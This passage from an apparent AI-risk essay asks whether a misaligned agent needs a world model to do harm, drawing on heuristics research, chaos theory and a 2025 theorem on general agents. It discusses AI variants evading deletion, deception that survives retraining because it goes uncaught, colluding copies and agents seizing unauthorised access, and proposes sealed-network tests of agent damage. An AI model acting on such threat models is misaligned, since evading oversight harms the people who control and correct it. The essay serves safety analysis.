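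Harmful behaviour could also spread among AI systems without any of them planning or predicting anything. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has argued that competition between AI companies already amounts to natural selection. If systems vary, and copies resemble their originals, then the variants that leave the most copies become common, whatever the reason for their success. Suppose that one copy in a million has a trait, such as evading deletion, that lets it multiply 5 per cent faster per generation than the rest. The ratio of copies with the trait to copies without it grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation, so copies with the trait make up half the population after ln(1,000,000)/ln(1.05), or about 283 generations.

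The philosopher Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, takes selection more seriously than arguments about instrumental goals, because evolution is known to produce selfish and aggressive creatures. But he and his co-author Simon Friederich distinguish domesticated AI from feral AI. Developers breed their systems much as farmers breed cattle, mostly for obedience and helpfulness. Blind selection would begin only if systems reproduced in the wild without humans choosing among them. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite themselves and leave descendants, is still domesticated, because an agent's chance of leaving descendants depends largely on its scores in coding tests that people chose.

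The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think the comparison with cattle is too reassuring. Farmers select for milk and meat, but AI developers select for intelligence, which could let a system escape control. Once developers release a model openly, other people can select for whatever they like, including skill at attacking computers. Boudry answers that chess engines have become much stronger without becoming any harder to control. He adds that thousands of breeders with different tastes produced many kinds of dog, so having many selectors makes a single selfish type less likely.

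The chess comparison is weak because a chess engine's knowledge and actions are limited to the game. The point about dogs is better, but Boudry accepts that people may breed AI systems that are addictive or good at attack, and he attributes the resulting harm to the people. Blaming them is fair, but it does not show that the AI needs to understand much to cause that harm. Breeders also can't select for traits they can't see. If developers retrain a model whenever they catch it deceiving someone, they discourage deception, but they also favour any deception they fail to catch.

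Boudry expects that self-replicating AI will probably get loose at some point, through accident or malice. It would then be hard to eradicate, because imperfect attempts would spare the variants best at surviving, as antibiotics do with bacteria. He predicts a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and the people who fight them, with neither side winning for good. This gives some reason to doubt that blind selection would lead to human extinction, but an arms race could still produce large disasters.

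### The models may be learnable

Other critics accept that a dangerous agent has to understand the world, but deny that the world is too complex for it to learn. One argument against them draws on *computational* complexity, the computer science term for how quickly the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. The writer Ramez Naam has argued that most interesting problems get harder so quickly as they grow that extra intelligence helps little. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern lists the argument's premises and finds nearly all of them questionable or false.

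The standard example is a salesman who wants the shortest round trip through *n* cities. He has (*n* − 1)!/2 routes to choose from, which is about 61 million billion for 20 cities. No known method solves every large case in a reasonable time, but real maps are usually much easier than the worst cases. Gwern reports exact solutions for as many as 85,900 cities.

The salesman also doesn't need the shortest route. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible. Removing the last fraction of a per cent can take an enormous amount of computing, and few salesmen would find that worthwhile. The worst cases of some problems are hard even to approximate, but approximation helps often enough to make the theoretical barrier a poor guide to practice.

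An agent can also change the problem to make it easier. A warehouse robot that navigates badly does not need better vision if somebody sticks barcodes on the floor. Gwern's more worrying example is the National Security Agency, the American electronic spying service. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that it got round strong encryption without any mathematical breakthrough. It intercepted computers in the post and planted bugs in them, tapped the cables between data centres, and used legal orders to obtain keys.

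Finally, small advantages compound over many rounds. On Gwern's figures for 2016, the chess engine Komodo would win about 94 per cent of its games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. A smaller advantage needs more rounds. A player who wins 55 per cent of rounds wins about 84 per cent of 101-round matches and more than 99.9 per cent of 1,001-round matches. But this works only if the player can lose a round and continue. If an agent also has a 1 per cent chance in each round of being caught and permanently switched off, it has just over a one-in-three chance of lasting 101 rounds and almost no chance of lasting 1,001.

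Gwern also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that robots would not have to solve every hard problem to defeat humanity. They would only need to be smarter than us and have better "imperfect heuristics" than evolution gave us. Aaronson's point still requires the AI to be more capable than people, whereas the reply from simple rules works even if the AI's heuristics are only as good as ours.

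These are strong answers to Naam's argument about computing, but the argument from complexity is mostly about missing information. The salesman has a map, but someone plotting a coup has no equivalent, and calculation cannot supply facts that she has no way to find out. Heylighen argues that extra reasoning about societies and markets brings diminishing returns because reliable information runs out. He thinks that no system could predict exactly who will commit which crime and when, because nobody has the necessary data about people's passing feelings and circumstances.

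### Why chaos does not settle it

Arguments from chaos tend to prove too much. If long plans require detailed prediction, and chaos makes detailed prediction impossible, then people cannot carry out long plans either. Yet people have built empires and landed on the Moon. Anyone who exempts people from the argument has to say that people have already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world. That would have been a bad bet at any time in the past. For example, cholera seemed to strike London almost at random until the physician John Snow traced an 1854 outbreak to a water pump.

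This objection works well against the strong claim, since people do occasionally carry out seriously harmful plans. It is weaker against Barak and Edelman, who need only claim that people are already nearly as good at long-range strategy as anything can be.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on AI alignment, objected that Barak and Edelman had misapplied chaos theory. In many systems whose states stay within fixed bounds, every starting point eventually leads to the same long-run pattern. Weather is roughly like this, which is why forecasts for distant dates use the seasonal average.

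Kosoy argues that resources and technology have no such bounds on the scale that matters. Economies and technical knowledge have grown for a long time without settling into a fixed pattern. If two companies start at the same size, and one grows at 3 per cent a year and the other at 2 per cent, the faster one is 63 per cent larger after 50 years. Good and bad years make the gap fluctuate, but nothing pulls the companies back to the same size. An early advantage can therefore last, even in a noisy world.

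Barak replied that one can split such a system into a trend and chaotic noise, and that a fairly simple baseline captures the trend best because complicated rules are more sensitive to noise. He may be right about forecasting, but an agent can profit from growth without forecasting it better than others, as people with savings accounts do. If a simple baseline is enough to capture the trend, a simple rule may be enough to gather resources, so Barak's reply to Kosoy gives some support to the view that models are unnecessary.

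The outfielder uses feedback to adjust to the ball. An agent can also use feedback to control a system it cannot forecast, as a person does when she balances a broom on her palm. Suppose again that errors grow at rate *λ*, and that an agent measures the system at intervals of *τ* and pushes it back to within *ε* of where it should be. Between corrections, the deviation grows to at most *εe*^(*λτ*). If *λ* is 1 per day and the agent acts every six hours, the deviation never exceeds *ε* by more than about 28 per cent. Without correction, it would grow about ten-trillion-fold in 30 days, or until it reached the limits of the system.

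Sometimes a controller doesn't even need to measure the system's state. A double pendulum is a standard example of a chaotic system, but shaking it at a high enough frequency can hold it upright.

The physicist Freeman Dyson attributed a version of this idea to the computing pioneer John von Neumann, who supposedly promised that we would predict stable processes and control unstable ones. Dyson was summarising a lecture from about 1950, and Gwern notes that von Neumann may not have used those words. The lecture was about the weather, which is a weak example because more than 70 years later people can seed clouds but still can't steer a hurricane.

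A controller has to know which way to push and be able to push. Both are easy when balancing a broom. Markets are harder to control because traders look for patterns and act on them. AI Impacts therefore suggests treating markets as "anti-inductive", meaning that a pattern tends to disappear once enough people have found it. An agent that wanted to steer people would have to keep learning how they were responding to it. Feedback reduces the foresight an agent needs, but steering people who react still takes a good deal of understanding.

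### What each reply predicts

If simple rules are enough, crude systems are already worth worrying about. The damage they could do would depend mainly on how many copies people run, how much money and which passwords people give them, and how often an agent can fail before anyone stops it. A system could do badly on every test of understanding and still be dangerous. If agents need good models of the world but can learn them, a system with a poor model is fairly harmless, and the danger rises as its model improves. Tests of prediction and planning would then give some warning.

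Researchers could help separate these possibilities by giving a weak system and a strong one the same access in a sealed copy of a company's network, then measuring how much damage each can do. If simple rules are enough, the two should do about the same damage once the weak system has had enough attempts. If understanding matters, the strong system should do much more, and its lead should grow as tasks get longer, particularly if Richens and colleagues are right that agents which succeed at many-step goals must have learned a world model.

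The choice between these replies also affects what people should do. Limiting copying and access makes sense against crude agents, whatever they know. If the danger comes from understanding, developers also have to track what their systems have learned, because a system that understands its surroundings well may find a way to get access nobody gave it.

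## Do simple rules beat complex models when the future is uncertain?

Much of the case for doing without a model of the world comes from research on prediction. Since the 1970s, psychologists and statisticians have repeatedly found that rules ignoring most of the available information can predict as well as methods that use all of it, and sometimes better. If the same is true of the choices a misaligned agent has to make, the agent would lose little by not understanding the world. The findings are solid, but they cover too narrow a range of situations to support that conclusion.

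### How a false assumption can improve a forecast

Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015), in *The bias bias*, explain these results by splitting a method's error into parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

The same forecasting method can make different predictions when it is given different samples of past data. Bias is the gap between the average of those predictions and the true average of the thing predicted. Variance measures how widely the predictions scatter from sample to sample. Noise is the unpredictability that would remain even if the forecaster knew the true average.

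Suppose a baker owns two shops that sell, on average, 52 and 48 loaves a day, though she doesn't know these averages. Sales in each shop vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 10, so noise adds 10² = 100 to the expected squared error of any prediction. She has four days of records from each shop.

She could predict that each shop will sell its own average so far. This prediction has no bias, but an average of four days has a variance of 100/4 = 25. Or she could assume the shops are the same and predict the average of all eight days for both. The shops actually differ, so this prediction is off by 2 loaves on average, a squared bias of 4, but its variance is only 100/8 = 12.5.

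| Days of records per shop | Rule | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Separate averages | 0 | 25 | 100 | 125 |
| 4 | One average for both | 4 | 12.5 | 100 | 116.5 |
| 25 | Separate averages | 0 | 4 | 100 | 104 |
| 25 | One average for both | 4 | 2 | 100 | 106 |

With four days of records, the rigid rule predicts better even though it is wrong about the shops. The flexible rule overtakes it at 13 days. If sales were twice as variable, the flexible rule would need more than 50 days to overtake it. So a simple rule is most likely to predict better when data are scarce and noisy.

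Brighton and Gigerenzer find the same pattern in London's daily temperatures. When they fitted curves to 50 randomly chosen days, the most flexible curves matched those days best, but fairly simple curves predicted the rest of the year better. They think many researchers worry about bias and forget about variance.

### Take-the-best

The most studied simple rule is take-the-best, which chooses between two options using a single cue. Suppose someone wants to know which of two German cities is larger. She ranks the cues by how often each has pointed to the right answer in the past, then goes down the list until she reaches one on which the cities differ. If one city has a top-division football team and the other doesn't, she picks the city with the team and ignores the remaining cues.

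In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested take-the-best in 20 environments, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher drop-out rate. They fitted each method to part of the data and then scored it on the rest. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) give the averages:

| Method | Cues used, out of 7.7 on average | Correct on data used for fitting (%) | Correct on new data (%) |
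|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75 | 71 |
| Count the cues for each side | 7.7 | 73 | 69 |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77 | 68 |
| First cue that differs, in random order | 2.2 | 69 | 65 |

Multiple regression, which gives every cue its own best-fitting weight, described the old data best, but its accuracy fell nine percentage points on new data, compared with four for take-the-best. Take-the-best predicted the new data better while ignoring two-thirds of the cues, which is striking, but its lead was only three points on a task where guessing scores 50 per cent.

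Ordinary regression is also fairly weak when data are scarce, so Brighton and Gigerenzer tested take-the-best against stronger models on 83 German cities with nine cues, using 5,000 random splits of the data. It beat decision trees, a support vector machine and a small neural network at nearly every sample size. *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma* reports that it also did well on house prices, the lifespans of mammals and the biodiversity of the Galápagos islands. But the samples were tiny by modern standards, at most a few dozen cities or animals, and the neural network had a single layer, so we can't infer much from these results about a system trained on a large part of the internet.

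The reason take-the-best succeeds is less obvious than it seems. Brighton and Gigerenzer compared it with a "greedy" version that also uses one cue at a time, but allows for overlap between cues when it ranks them. Both versions have the same form and number of parameters. The greedy version fits old data better but predicts the sizes of German cities worse, because its ranking depends too much on which cities happen to be in the sample. However, it predicted better in an artificial environment where each cue outweighed all the later ones combined, which seems ideal for take-the-best. Even specialists had expected the opposite, so an agent choosing between rules could easily choose the wrong one.

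### Customers and portfolios

Shops want to know which past customers will buy again, so they don't send catalogues to people who have lost interest. Many managers use the hiatus rule, which treats a customer as inactive if she has bought nothing for a set period, often nine months. According to *Taking Heuristics Seriously* (Gigerenzer, 2016), two business professors, Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim, were annoyed that managers refused to use better methods. They compared the rule with a standard statistical model that estimates how often customers buy and how quickly they drop out.

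They fitted the model to 40 weeks of purchases and tested both methods on the next 40 weeks. The hiatus rule was right about 83 per cent of a clothing retailer's customers, against 75 per cent for the model. It was also more accurate for an airline, by 77 to 74 per cent, and the two methods tied at 77 per cent for an online music shop. Gigerenzer reports the same result at a dozen other companies.

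However, the rule drew on managers' experience. They recommended the cut-off, nine months for the airline and six for the music shop, using some of what they had learned from years of watching customers. A newcomer who chose three weeks would have counted most of the airline's regular passengers as lost.

The portfolio experiments avoid this difficulty because the rule has no number to choose. An investor with *N* funds puts 1/*N* of her money into each. In *1/N*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006) compared this equal split with 14 methods that use past returns to choose the next month's investments, testing them on seven sets of monthly returns. None consistently beat the equal split on trading volume, risk-adjusted return or the Sharpe ratio, which is a portfolio's return above that of a safe investment, divided by the volatility of that extra return.

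Optimisation magnifies small errors. DeMiguel and colleagues imagine two assets that both return 8 per cent a year, have the same volatility and move almost exactly together, with a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio holds half in each. Suppose an investor wrongly estimates the first asset's return at 9 per cent. The standard formula sets the two holdings in proportion to 9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08 and 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91. Scaled to total 100 per cent, the holdings are 635 per cent of her money in the first asset and minus 535 per cent in the second. An error of one percentage point would therefore lead her to borrow and sell an amount of the second asset worth more than five times her wealth.

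With enough data, the standard optimiser would beat an equal split. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that it would need more than 3,000 months of returns (about 250 years) for 25 assets and more than 6,000 months (about 500 years) for 50. Investors typically use five or ten years of returns. Optimisers should also do better when there are few assets and the best portfolio is much better than an equal split.

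Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the test with returns up to 2023. Again, no method beat the equal split on every set of portfolios, but more methods than before beat it on at least one. One optimiser, which pulls its estimates of returns towards a common value, had a Sharpe ratio of 0.458 on a set of American share portfolios, against 0.194 for the equal split. On a set of industry portfolios, its ratio was 0.066 against 0.221. The equal split therefore looks more like a safe default than the best method. DeMiguel and colleagues present it in roughly this way, saying that they use it as a benchmark and are not recommending it.

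### When the other side reacts

People who predict customer behavior or share prices don't face an individual opponent trying to outwit them. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments in which pairs of programs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. In each round, both programs chose to cooperate or defect. Each got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 point if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 points and the other got none.

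Tit for tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won the first tournament of 14 entries. It was also the shortest program. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, without predicting what that player will do next. Axelrod published the results and invited new entries, and tit for tat won again against 61 others, whose designers knew it had won the first time.

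This is probably the best evidence that a simple rule can cope with others who react. However, one of the losing programs had a small world model, which it used to estimate how likely its opponent was to cooperate after each of its own moves and to choose the moves that would score best in the long run. It finished tenth because it started by assuming that opponents would not respond to its behaviour, so it defected at once and provoked retaliation. Axelrod calculated that with a more optimistic starting assumption it would have won the first tournament by a wide margin.

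Tit for tat then turned out to do badly with noise. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, each keeps copying the other's last move, so they take turns defecting until another accident changes the pattern. If accidents are rare and the game is long, the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four possible combinations of moves. Each player then averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing coins, instead of the 3 points they would get by always cooperating.

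In the early 1990s, the biologist Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund found rules that handle noise better. One is a generous tit for tat that forgives about a third of defections. Another is to repeat the last move if it scored 3 or 5 points and otherwise switch, which restores cooperation two rounds after a single accident. Noise therefore changed which simple rule was right, and a player committed to tit for tat would have done worse. But both of the better rules are still very simple, so this is not evidence that the players needed complex models.

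In a 2004 rerun of the tournament, a team from the University of Southampton took the top three places by entering 60 programs, many of which recognised one another from their opening moves. Some then sacrificed their own scores to raise those of others. This is worrying for anyone who expects many copies of an AI system to act together, because the team won with programs that didn't have to understand much.

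However, the players had only two moves, knew the payoffs and saw what the other side had done. Their opponents could react during a game but could not rewrite their own programs or expel a cheat from the tournament. People who discover an agent stealing money can change their strategy and shut the agent out.

### Heuristics as very strong assumptions

The baker could also combine her two rules by starting from the overall average and moving part of the way towards each shop's own average. With four days of records, moving a quarter of the way would give an expected squared error of about 115.5, lower than with either rule. With 25 days, the best compromise is to move two-thirds of the way, which brings the error down to 103.3. Treating the shops as identical is the extreme case in which she doesn't move at all, as if she were so sure of her assumption that no evidence could change it.

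*Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) proves that the same is true of well-known heuristics. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a prior, her beliefs before she sees the data, and updates it on the evidence. In the paper's model, she knows which way each cue points but not how strongly. Her prior for each cue's weight is half a bell curve of width *η*, starting at zero. As *η* shrinks, the expected weights all approach the same value, *η*√(2/π), whatever the data. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter when comparing two options, so in the limit she counts the cues that favor each one. A similar model produces take-the-best when she has an infinitely strong prior that the cues are unrelated to one another.

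They then tested the whole range of priors on Czerlinski's 20 data sets. A prior of medium strength predicted best on every data set, at every sample size. When the methods were given the direction of each cue in advance, even ordinary regression beat counting, so regression had lost earlier partly because it got the directions wrong. More data also helped regression, which lost to take-the-best on house prices with 20 training cases but beat it with 100.

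This is a strong objection to the idea that ignoring information is an advantage in itself. A reasoner with a suitable prior does at least as well by using all the information and giving weak evidence little weight. But someone facing real uncertainty may not know which prior is suitable. *Robust Priors for Regularized Regression* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love, 2021) offers a practical answer, which is to start from a heuristic's solution and let the data pull the model away from it. On the same 20 data sets, this worked well whether the pull was weak or strong.

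The most important consequence for the argument about AI is that a sophisticated agent can always fall back on simple rules. It can use the equal split when it has ten years of data and something cleverer when it has more. Research on heuristics therefore gives no reason to expect capable agents to do *worse* than crude ones, though how much better they do is still a question.

### Where extra effort pays

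Tavoni, Doi and colleagues measured this in *The complexity dividend* (2019), using a simple guessing task. A hidden source gives off blurred signals of its position and occasionally jumps somewhere new. The task is to predict its next position. They compared the ideal Bayesian calculation with seven simpler strategies, ranging from combining several memories of different lengths to repeating the latest signal.

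The most complex strategy was always the most accurate, but each increase in complexity brought a smaller gain than the last. Over most conditions, a very simple strategy came within 10 per cent of the ideal. If the source jumps constantly or the signals are very blurred, past signals are of little use and the long-run average is nearly the best available guess. If the signals are sharp and jumps are rare, repeating the latest signal is enough. Complex strategies were worth the added complexity only when jumps were rare and the signals were moderately blurred, because past signals then held useful information that was hard to extract.

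This pattern fits the view that complexity reduces the benefit of intelligence, because all the strategies do about equally badly when uncertainty is high. But Tavoni and colleagues gave their strategies the correct probability of a jump and the correct amount of blur. In Knight's terms this is risk, not uncertainty, which is why the ideal calculation could never lose. A planner who had to estimate those numbers from a short record would face the same problem as the portfolio optimisers.

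There is some evidence of the same effect in language models. In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) varied how long seven models reasoned before answering two kinds of questions. Some had definite answers, while others, such as forecasts of one-off events and open-ended dilemmas, had no reliable basis for one. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy on the deeply uncertain questions by about 17 percentage points (plausible range 8 to 26), but caused no such drop on the questions with definite answers.

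The effect was clear in the middle-sized models, in the same direction but inconclusive in the two most advanced ones, and absent or reversed in the two weakest. It is also hard to say what counts as an accurate answer to an open-ended dilemma. The results are a reason to doubt that more thinking always helps an AI, but the models only answered questions and never had to act on an answer, see what happened and try again.

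### Twelve thousand predictors and twelve months of data

In finance, by contrast, Bryan Kelly, Semyon Malamud and Kangying Zhou argued in 2024 that very large models predict stock returns better than small ones, even with very little data. They turned 15 economic variables into 12,000 predictors and fitted them to 12 months of returns. Their method then did well at deciding when to hold more or fewer American shares. On the usual account of bias and variance, a model with a thousand times as many parameters as observations should predict very poorly.

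Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, found that the method amounts to a simple rule. With so many predictors, the forecast becomes a weighted average of the past 12 months' returns, with more weight on months when economic conditions were similar to today's. Most of these conditions change slowly, so the most similar months are nearly always the most recent ones. The method therefore buys shares after they have risen, a strategy called momentum, and takes smaller positions when conditions have been volatile. Momentum happened to work over the period studied.

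Nagel checked this by altering the returns so that rises tended to be followed by falls. A method that learned from its data should have stopped buying after rises, but this one kept buying and did badly. He also scrambled the economic variables in a way that removed most of their useful information but kept their slow movement, and the method performed almost as well as before.

Daniel Buncic (2025) separately criticizes how the forecasts were scored. The method depends on random numbers, so Kelly and colleagues ran it many times. According to Nagel, Buncic shows that larger models no longer do better than smaller ones if the forecasts from those runs are averaged before scoring. Kelly and Malamud reply that averaging many small models in effect produces a large one. This is a fair point, and Brighton and Gigerenzer likewise accept that combining models can reduce variance. It also means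 that "complex" is ambiguous in this debate, since an average of small models could count as either simple or complex.

Nagel's tests are convincing for models trained on 12 months of data, but they don't show that large models can't learn. Nagel says that with a very long record, the same method would search for past months that actually resembled the present. He also starts from the machine learning finding that models with far more parameters than observations can fit their training data perfectly and still predict well. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to whether noise will mislead an AI system, and a large language model learns from far more than 12 observations.

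### From predicting to acting

A simple rule that beats a complex model may still not be accurate enough to carry out a plan. Take-the-best was right 71 per cent of the time and regression 68 per cent. If a plan needs ten correct judgements in a row, an agent using take-the-best would succeed about 3 per cent of the time, and one using regression about 2 per cent. The experiments on take-the-best show that sophistication adds little when data are scarce, but not that a crude agent would achieve its goals. A defender of premise 2, that long plans need an accurate model, could accept all of these results and say that neither agent had an accurate enough model.

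Acting gives an agent feedback, which these forecasters lacked. Todd and Gigerenzer describe a case where this favours simple rules. A parent bird with one insect and several hungry chicks could calculate which feeding schedule would produce the most growth over the coming weeks, or it could use a simple rule such as feeding the hungriest chick each time. Rules that used one cue produced more total growth than rules that looked ahead, because errors accumulated the further ahead the forecast went. But the bird can keep trying because the chicks stay in the nest and wait for the next insect. An agent that defrauds a bank doesn't get the same chance, because the bank secures its accounts after the first loss.

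The shortage of data also affects some harmful tasks much more than others. An agent sending fraudulent emails gets thousands of results a day and can soon learn which messages work, so a flexible model should overtake a fixed rule, as it does for the baker after 13 days. An agent trying to take over a country has only a handful of historical examples, most of them from countries quite unlike its target. A simple rule may do as well as an elaborate forecast for that agent, but only because both are unreliable. This is close to Barak and Edelman's view that extra intelligence stops helping at long range.

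Finding a simple rule that works can also be hard. Experienced managers chose the hiatus, and a psychologist who had studied the prisoner's dilemma for years submitted tit for tat. Evolution can also find such rules. Brighton and Gigerenzer describe ants that measure a possible nest by leaving a scent trail inside it, then counting how often they cross the trail on a second visit. An ant doesn't need to understand why fewer crossings mean a bigger nest, but the rule took a very large number of ants to evolve.

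Training, like evolution, could supply an AI system with useful habits for any task that resembles its training tasks, which now include a good deal of hacking and negotiation. An agent facing a new kind of task would have to work out which habits still applied. Gigerenzer says relying on one good reason suits situations where other reasons matter little, samples are small and behaviour is unstable. Checking those conditions takes some knowledge of the situation, though much less than a full model would require.

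Defenders can also use simple rules. In work with the Bank of England, Gigerenzer and colleagues found that crude measures of a bank's debt predicted failures among the world's most complex banks better than the elaborate risk-weighted measures regulators normally use. A spending limit on an AI agent is a similarly crude rule, and it works without anyone having to predict what the agent will try to buy.

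### An experiment on acting agents

Comparing a weak system with a strong one in a sealed network would show whether capability matters, but the two would differ in many ways besides their world models. A better-controlled experiment would give four agents the same goal, tools and number of actions in a simulated company. The goal could be harmless but still require access, such as collecting hidden tokens from restricted accounts while staff and security software try to prevent it.

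- One agent follows a few fixed rules.
- Another has a larger stock of rules and keeps whichever ones have been working.
- A third learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan.
- The last one plans with a copy of the simulator, so it knows the true odds of every result, though not how the dice will fall.

The experimenters would then vary the task's length, the amount of practice, how much the company changes without warning, and whether the defenders learn from each attempt. They should also include runs in which being caught once ends the game. The score would be the number of tokens collected, since an agent can forecast badly and still get in.

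If simple rules are enough, the two rule-following agents should keep up with the planners even on long tasks against defenders who learn. If agents need a model but can acquire one, the third agent should pull ahead of the rule-followers with practice and approach the fourth. If the argument from complexity is right, the third agent should stay far behind the fourth on long tasks however much it practises, and the rule-followers should fail too. If even the agent with the simulator fails, then chance or the defenders are stopping it, and a better model would not help.

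A simulated company is much simpler than a real one, so we would learn more if the learning agent failed than if it succeeded. The experimenters would also have to write the fixed rules before seeing the company. Otherwise they would do part of the agent's work themselves by using their understanding of the company to write the rules, just as managers' experience went into the hiatus rule.

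## Does pursuing goals over many steps require a world model?

A mathematical proof could settle part of this question without an experiment. If someone proved that any agent that reliably reaches many-step goals must know how its surroundings work, we would know that simple rules alone could not produce one. People have tried to prove something like this since 1970. The best result so far, from 2025, comes close for agents that can do a very wide range of things, but it has little bearing on an agent with a single harmful skill.

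### Good regulators and robot insects

A regulator keeps some outcome steady despite disturbances, as a control tower keeps planes landing safely in snow. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, measured a regulator's success by the entropy of the outcome, which is lowest when the outcome is always the same. They proved that, among the most successful regulators, the simplest always takes the same action when the system is in a given state. They called such a regulator a model of the system because the system's state determines the regulator's actions, and concluded that a successful brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

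That conclusion goes far beyond what the proof shows. A brick that holds a door steady in every wind is a perfect regulator, and it counts as a model of the wind because it behaves the same way whatever the wind. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, makes a similar complaint about a regulator that copies its input to its output. He adds that the proof assumes the regulator sees the system's state perfectly. Conant and Ashby admit that some of the best regulators are not models, though they call these unnecessarily complex.

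Wentworth also describes a situation in which a regulator does need a model. The regulator receives information in two rounds, and the second determines which of many problems it must solve. It has to store something from the first round until then, and it stores as little as it can while still acting optimally. Wentworth proves that if the possible problems are varied enough, what it stores must be equivalent to the probability of each state of the system, given the first round of information. Similarly, a night nurse can leave a one-word note if the morning doctor will only decide whether to send the patient home, but has to record the patient's probable condition if the doctor might have to make any kind of decision.

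Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) defend the old idea differently in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*. They accept that researchers have built many systems that perform tasks apparently without a model, but show that an observer can still interpret any successful regulator as if it had one. This is a weaker claim, since it concerns how an observer can interpret the agent.

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1990) argued that AI researchers had put far too much effort into internal models. His slogan, developed in *Intelligence without Representation*, was that the world is its own best model. His robot insects kept sensing and reacting to their surroundings, much as the outfielder keeps watching the ball. This approach only works if the robot can sense everything that matters.

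### What the 2025 theorem assumes

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask whether Brooks's approach could ever lead to an agent as flexible as a person. They work at Google DeepMind, and their answer is no, given certain assumptions about the world:

- It has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in.
- Each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, which never changes.
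- The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent.

In the paper, a world model is a set of estimates of those probabilities. A goal is to reach some state immediately, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be combined in sequence or as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either fix a machine through a fixed series of repairs or find an engineer and raise the alarm. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

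The agent's failure rate, *δ*, is relative to the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − *δ*) times the best agent's. If *δ* is 0.1 and the best agent would fix the machine or find the engineer half the time, the robot must do so at least 45 per cent of the time. So the agent doesn't have to succeed often on goals that are hard even for the best agent.

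### How to read a model off an agent's choices

The proof gives the agent a series of either-or choices. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens with probability *P* at each push. An onlooker who wants to know *P* asks the robot to push the door ten times and offers it two goals. One is for the door to open at most *r* times, and the other is for it to open more than *r* times. The robot has to commit to a goal with its first move, say by turning left for "at most" and right for "more than".

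If *P* is 0.3, the door has a 38 per cent chance of opening at most twice and a 65 per cent chance of opening at most three times. A robot that chooses well will turn right when *r* is 2 and left when *r* is 3, so the onlooker can infer that the door opens about three times in ten. The robot doesn't have to be perfect. Turning left when *r* is 2 would cut its chance of success from 62 to 38 per cent, so any robot with a failure rate below 0.38 has to switch from right to left at the same value of *r*. The onlooker can recover the whole model by repeating this for every state, action and result, without looking inside the robot.

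Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each recovered probability is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

A short argument gives almost the same formula. The better of the two goals always has a probability of at least ½, so whichever goal the agent picks must have a probability of at least (1 − *δ*)/2. Over *n* pushes, the number of openings has an average of *nP* and a variance of *nP*(1 − *P*). By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that this number is *t* or more away from the average is at most *nP*(1 − *P*)/*t*². The agent must therefore switch while *r* is within about √(2*nP*(1 − *P*)/(1 − *δ*)) of *nP*. Dividing by *n* gives the bound, but with *n* in place of the *n* − 1 that Richens and colleagues have. The error shrinks with the square root of *n* for the same reason that an opinion poll's does.

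| True probability *P* | Failure rate *δ* | Goal depth *n* | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 501 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.021 |

The bound is useless at depth 2, since a blind guess of 0.5 can never be wrong by more than 0.5, but it is informative at depth 51. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9, whose chance of success may be only a tenth of the best agent's, still needs a model as good as the one required at depth 51 if it maintains that failure rate up to depth 501.

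The last row concerns rare events. If something happens once in a hundred tries, an agent can be competent at goals up to 51 sub-goals deep while its choices are consistent with believing that it never happens, or happens three times as often as it does. To guarantee an estimate within 10% of the true rate, the agent would have to be competent at goals about 22,000 sub-goals deep. A competent agent may therefore misjudge the chance that a particular clerk will notice something odd, and unlikely events like this ruin many schemes.

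Richens and colleagues also tried the method on an agent in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent learned from a record of random moves, and longer records made it more competent, but it always failed completely at some goals and so never met the theorem's condition. The average error in the recovered model still fell, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the goal depth that the agent could handle well on average. This suggests that the method can work even when the theorem's strictest assumption fails, although a world of 20 states is far simpler than a company or a government.

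### Goals that need no model

Another theorem in the same paper covers agents whose goals must all come true immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent always chooses perfectly, nobody can recover the world's probabilities from its choices. Someone who has to open a jar with one of two tools needs to know which tool works more often, but not how often either works. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with only immediate goals do not have to learn a world model.

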